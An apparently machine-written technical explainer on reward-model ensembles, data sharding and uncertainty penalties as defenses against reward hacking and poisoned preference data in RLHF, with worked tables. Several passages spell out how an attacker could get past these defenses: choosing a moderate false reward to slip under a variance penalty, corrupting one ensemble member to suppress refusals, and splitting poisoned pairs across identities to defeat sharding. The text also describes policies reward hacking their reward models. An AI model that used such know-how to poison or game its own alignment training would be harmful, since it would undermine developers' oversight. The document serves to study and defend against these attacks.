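Developers can adjust a reward model's scores before the optimizer uses them, instead of stopping optimization early. They can train several reward models (an ensemble) and count a high score in full only when the models agree, or they can subtract points from responses that the reward model has little basis for judging. Researchers designed both methods to counter ordinary reward error, not to detect a falsehood that every model has learned.

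### Five models and a false reward of 4

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores that k reward models give the same response:

- The mean, (1/k) · Σ rᵢ.
- The minimum, min rᵢ, which keeps only the lowest score.
- The mean minus λ times the variance of the k scores, where λ sets the strength of the penalty for disagreement.

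Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also tried the median and the mean minus the standard deviation.

Suppose one of five models is corrupted and scores the target behavior 4 points too high, and all other scores are zero. The table gives the false reward that remains after each rule, using λ = 0.5, the value that worked best for best-of-n in Coste and colleagues' experiments.

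| Rule | One corrupted | Three corrupted | All five corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.8 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Median | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | −0.48 | 0.48 | 4 |
| Mean − standard deviation | −0.8 | 0.44 | 4 |

The mean dilutes the false reward in proportion to the number of clean models. The median removes it until the corrupted models form a majority, and the minimum removes it as long as at least one model is clean. At β = 0.5, exponential tilting under the mean would raise the behavior's rate from 0.1% to 0.5% with one corrupted model, 11% with three and 75% with five.

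The variance penalty grows with the square of the false reward, so it filters out large false rewards better than small ones. With three corrupted models, the surviving reward peaks at 0.75 points when the false reward is 2.5 and turns negative above 5, so an attacker would do best with a moderate false reward. The standard-deviation penalty has no such peak because it grows in proportion to the false reward.

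### One corrupted model can veto a good answer

These figures assume that the corrupted model raises the target behavior's score. Bradley–Terry training determines only the difference between two responses' scores, so a model that has learned a 4-point false lead might instead score the target normally and everything else 4 points too low. It might also raise the target's score by part of the 4 points and lower the other scores by the rest. The next table shows how much of the false lead remains when only one of the five models is corrupted.

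| Rule | Target raised by 4 | Target raised by 2, others lowered by 2 | Others lowered by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | −0.48 | 0.8 | 2.08 |
| Mean − standard deviation | −0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

The minimum rule blocks a single corrupted model that scores a response too high, but if that model scores it too low, the minimum is that low score regardless of the four clean models. An attacker can therefore suppress a good behavior, such as refusing harmful requests, by corrupting one model. If refusals make up half of responses, β = 0.5, and one model scores them 4 points too low, tilting under the minimum would cut them to 0.03%, compared with 17% under the mean. The policy would then give its other likely responses to those prompts, which may include compliance.

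Even uncorrupted reward models can cause problems for the minimum and the median. Adding a constant to all of a model's scores on one prompt leaves its Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, so two equally good models may differ by several points on every response to that prompt. The minimum is then usually the score from the model with the lowest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues fix this by adding a small term to the loss, η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², which pulls the sum of each pair's scores toward zero. On a poisoned pair, this term would push a corrupted model toward the middle column of the table, where the minimum lets through half of the false lead.

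### Ensembles trained on the same data

Coste and colleagues reused the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. Their 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled pairs of responses for 46,000 instructions, and in one version of the data they flipped 25% of the labels at random. They trained five small reward models on the same labels, varying only the random seed, which set the scoring layer's starting values and the order of the data. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model.

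With reward models of 44 million parameters, the ensembles raised the final gold score of best-of-n by up to about 30% on clean labels and 75% on noisy ones (70% in the abstract), compared with the average single model. Best-of-n chose from up to 12,500 samples per prompt. There was no overoptimization when the ensemble used the minimum score or a variance penalty, but using the mean led to overoptimization on the noisy labels.

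Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Over 3,000 steps without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

With noisy labels, the variance of the five models' scores grew about 2.5-fold during PPO when the policy optimized their mean, but only about 20% under a variance penalty with λ = 0.1. Optimizing the mean moved the policy toward responses that some of the models overrated.

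These experiments tested random label errors, not deliberate poisoning. All five models trained on the same flipped labels, but they initially disagreed more than models trained on clean labels. Each model probably learned the random flips differently, whereas a trigger gives every model the same simple rule to learn. If enough of the data is poisoned for one model to learn that rule, models that differ only in their seeds will probably learn it too. The last column of the first table covers this case.

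Eisenstein and colleagues got a less hopeful result with human labels. They pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. They used these to compare ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. All the models did about equally well on held-out data, but when two from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time.

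On a summarization task, best-of-n with an ensemble of five separately pretrained 3-billion-parameter reward models beat the SFT policy in 90% of comparisons, as judged by a larger reward model. The win rate was 87.3% when the five models shared their pretraining and 85.3% with a single model. Separately pretrained ensembles also led to the least overoptimization in PPO, but did not eliminate it.

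The ensembles failed wherever all their members made the same mistake. In the human preference data for a chat assistant, about 8% of preferred responses and 8% of rejected ones were lists. After PPO, lists made up roughly half of the outputs from policies trained on three of the five reward models, and from the policy trained on the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length under the ensemble, although annotators had preferred only slightly longer ones. These errors arose without deliberate corruption, because the five models extrapolated in the same direction from the same data. Since the models agreed, the ensemble appeared certain.

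The labels may explain part of the gap between Coste and colleagues' results and Eisenstein and colleagues'. Coste and colleagues used labels from a gold model, which carry none of the annotators' shared habits, so the remaining errors mostly varied from one small reward model to the next. The ensemble in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) failed in much the same way as Eisenstein and colleagues'. Several language models, rather than the policy itself, graded the policy's maths solutions. The reward became smoother, but late in training it kept rising while true accuracy on grade-school word problems fell.

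*Alignment Tampering* comes closest to a case where every ensemble member has the same corruption, because the bias is in the preference data itself. Only the preferred response contained the bias in 41.2% of the training pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.12%, so reward models trained on different random subsets would all learn the bias. The paper tested a reward model made by averaging the weights of several others, a lower-compute substitute for an ensemble. PPO against this model reached a 100% bias rate sooner than against any other reward model tested. InfoRM and RRM, two other reward models designed to resist reward hacking, slowed the bias but also slowed the improvement in quality.

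### The price in honest reward

Conservative rules shrink the lead of good answers over ordinary ones whenever reward models disagree more about the good answers. Suppose an excellent but unusual answer scores 2 points above an ordinary one on average, and the five models' scores have a standard deviation of 1 for the excellent answer and 0.3 for the ordinary one. The lowest of five normally distributed scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations below their mean. The minimum rule therefore shrinks the excellent answer's lead from 2 points to 1.2, and the variance penalty with λ = 0.5 shrinks it to about 1.6. At β = 0.5, tilting would multiply the odds of the excellent answer by 55 under the mean but only by 11 under the minimum.

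If all five models have learned a false reward equally well, these rules don't reduce it, so they could increase a poisoned response's advantage over unpoisoned ones. In the example, a target response with a 4-point false reward outscores the excellent answer by 2 points under the mean and by 2.8 under the minimum.

Conservative aggregation has reduced performance only slightly in tests. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum did worst overall and the mean was usually at or near the top, but the differences were slight. The more conservative rules did slightly better only for the smaller reward models on summarization. In Coste and colleagues' noisy best-of-n test, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty won nearly the same share of comparisons against a single reward model (57.8%, 58.3% and 58.2%), although only the mean's gold score eventually fell.

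### Giving each model its own data

The simplest way to keep poisoned pairs out of at least one reward model's training set is to divide the data into disjoint shards and train a model on each. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) explains that majority voting over such models resists poisoning, assuming the attacker controls few examples relative to the whole dataset.

The guarantee holds because one poisoned example can corrupt at most one shard, and so change at most one vote. Moving a vote from the leading option to the runner-up narrows the gap by two, so k poisoned examples cannot change the winner if the leader is ahead by at least 2k + 1 votes. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022) extends the idea to models that output a number, as reward models do, by taking the median of an odd number of them. With five reward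 models, the median stays within the range of the clean scores unless poison reaches three shards.

That is a weak guarantee for preference data, where an attacker may control thousands of pairs. If a developer randomly divided the data from Rando and Tramèr's 5% attack into five shards, each shard would hold about 425 poisoned pairs, and 5% of each model's training data would still be poisoned. If all the poisoned pairs came from one contractor and the developer sharded by contractor, only one of the five models would be trained on them. The attacker could get around this by submitting pairs under several identities.

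Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, tested an ensemble of policies, rather than reward models, against poisoned preferences. They split the Anthropic preference data into 20 shards, trained a model on each with DPO, and had the 20 models vote on every token. The attack, taken from PoisonBench, altered 10% of the pairs so that the model would mention a chosen entity. The table gives attack success at a sampling temperature of 0.8 for the three most successful attacks on a single model and for the strongest attack on Gemma2-2B.

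| Model and entity | Single model | 20 models voting |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, Tesla | 48.9% | 5.7% |
| OLMo-1B, Trump | 47.0% | 1.9% |
| Qwen1.5-4B, immigration | 40.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma2-2B, Tesla | 13.3% | 1.1% |

The ensemble did better in all 24 comparisons, across three models, four entities and two temperatures. The formal guarantee can't explain this, because 20 votes can protect against at most nine altered pairs and the attack altered thousands. Each model may have learned the attack less well because its shard was smaller. Voting also suppresses anything that most members don't do. If 20 models each choose between two tokens and have a 30% probability of picking the attacker's, that token wins a majority 1.7% of the time. At 70%, it wins 95% of the time. No single model in the test mentioned the entity that reliably, so the result doesn't show what would happen with an attack that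 nearly always works, such as Rando and Tramèr's at a 10% poisoning rate.

An ensemble of reward models wouldn't automatically have this protection. Averaging scores keeps a false reward at full size if all the models share it, whereas a vote between tokens can discard a minority preference. Some researchers use ensembles earlier, to remove poisoned pairs before the reward model trains on them. *SAFER* (2025) lists COBRA, by Haider and colleagues, among several methods that clean preference data with heuristics or ensembles.

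Sharding gives up some of the benefit of ensembles against ordinary error. Coste and colleagues gave every model the full dataset because less data led to higher validation loss and worse performance. Khalaf and colleagues reused that setup with 10,000 to 80,000 training examples and saw more reward hacking when the reward model had less data. As a rough estimate from the scaling rule of Aouad and colleagues, cutting 46,000 comparisons into five shards lowers the upper limit on each model's gain by about 7%, and 20 shards lower it by about 14%. Combining the models should recover part of that. Running them also takes more compute. In a separate test with 500 small models, Ghitu and Wicker measured 150 seconds per response on one GPU, against 0.3 seconds for one model, though running the models in parallel would remove the delay.

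Validation accuracy did not reveal Rando and Tramèr's poisoned reward models, and it would not reveal a corrupted shard either. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), randomly swapping 10% of the preference labels lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. Comparing the scores of the ensemble's models on triggered prompts would expose the one trained on the corrupted shard, but only if the developer happened to include such prompts.

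### Penalizing what the reward model hasn't seen

Uncertainty penalties can also apply to a single reward model's scores. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces the idea with two actions, one with a true reward of 1 and many observations, and the other with a true reward of 0 and a single noisy observation. With noise of standard deviation 1, choosing the higher observed average picks the worse action about 16% of the time, however often the better one has been tried. The lower-confidence-bound rule subtracts from each average a penalty that shrinks as the number of observations grows, so a single lucky observation no longer makes the worse action win.

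*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) applies the rule to best-of-n by picking the response with the highest lower bound. It proves that the shortfall from the best available choice shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The rule protects against having too few comparisons, but poisoned pairs add to that number. If the penalty on triggered prompts shrinks at the same rate with the number of triggered pairs, raising the poison in Rando and Tramèr's dataset from 0.5% to 5% would cut the penalty by about two thirds while increasing the attacker's false reward.

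*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) trains one reward model to output a distribution of scores and subtracts 10 times its uncertainty from the reward during PPO. The runs stayed stable over long training and ended with the best performance of the methods compared. The model's uncertainty estimate was sensitive to corrupted data, but contradictory labels raise uncertainty more easily than a trigger whose labels all agree.

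*From Curiosity to Caution* measures unfamiliarity in another way, without relying on the preference data. Its method for best-of-n takes the hidden state h(x, y) that the reward model computes at one of its layers, and trains a small second network P to predict it for ordinary responses written by the policy. The prediction error is small on text like that and larger on unusual text. The score becomes

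r(x, y) − λ · ‖P(x, y) − h(x, y)‖²

Yu, Wu and Block tested it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy and up to 512 samples per prompt. They trained P only on answers to grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), but also tested on harder maths (MATH-500) and difficult reasoning tasks outside maths (BIG-Bench Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
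|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with the penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% with fewer samples, so adding the penalty beat the reward model alone even at a well-chosen n. The paper reports that accuracy rose steadily with n, but its figures show a drop of 1.5 points from the peak. On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best, which is better evidence of the reward model's poor performance there than of the penalty's effect.

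The paper includes no poisoned reward model. In principle, the method could catch something an ensemble misses, because it penalizes text that is rare for the policy even when every reward model scores it with high confidence. In one comparison, the best setting gave unfamiliarity a weight of 0.8, where 1.0 would ignore the reward entirely. If the other 0.2 went to the reward, being 1 standard deviation more unfamiliar than competing responses would cancel a false reward of 4 standard deviations.

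An uncertainty penalty would probably miss several kinds of poison. Praise for a soft drink in an otherwise ordinary answer may not register as unfamiliar. If the trigger was absent from the predictor's training data, all responses to a triggered prompt might receive similar penalties, and an equal penalty doesn't change which response scores highest. If the attacker had also poisoned the SFT data, the policy would routinely produce the target behavior, and the predictor would learn it as typical.
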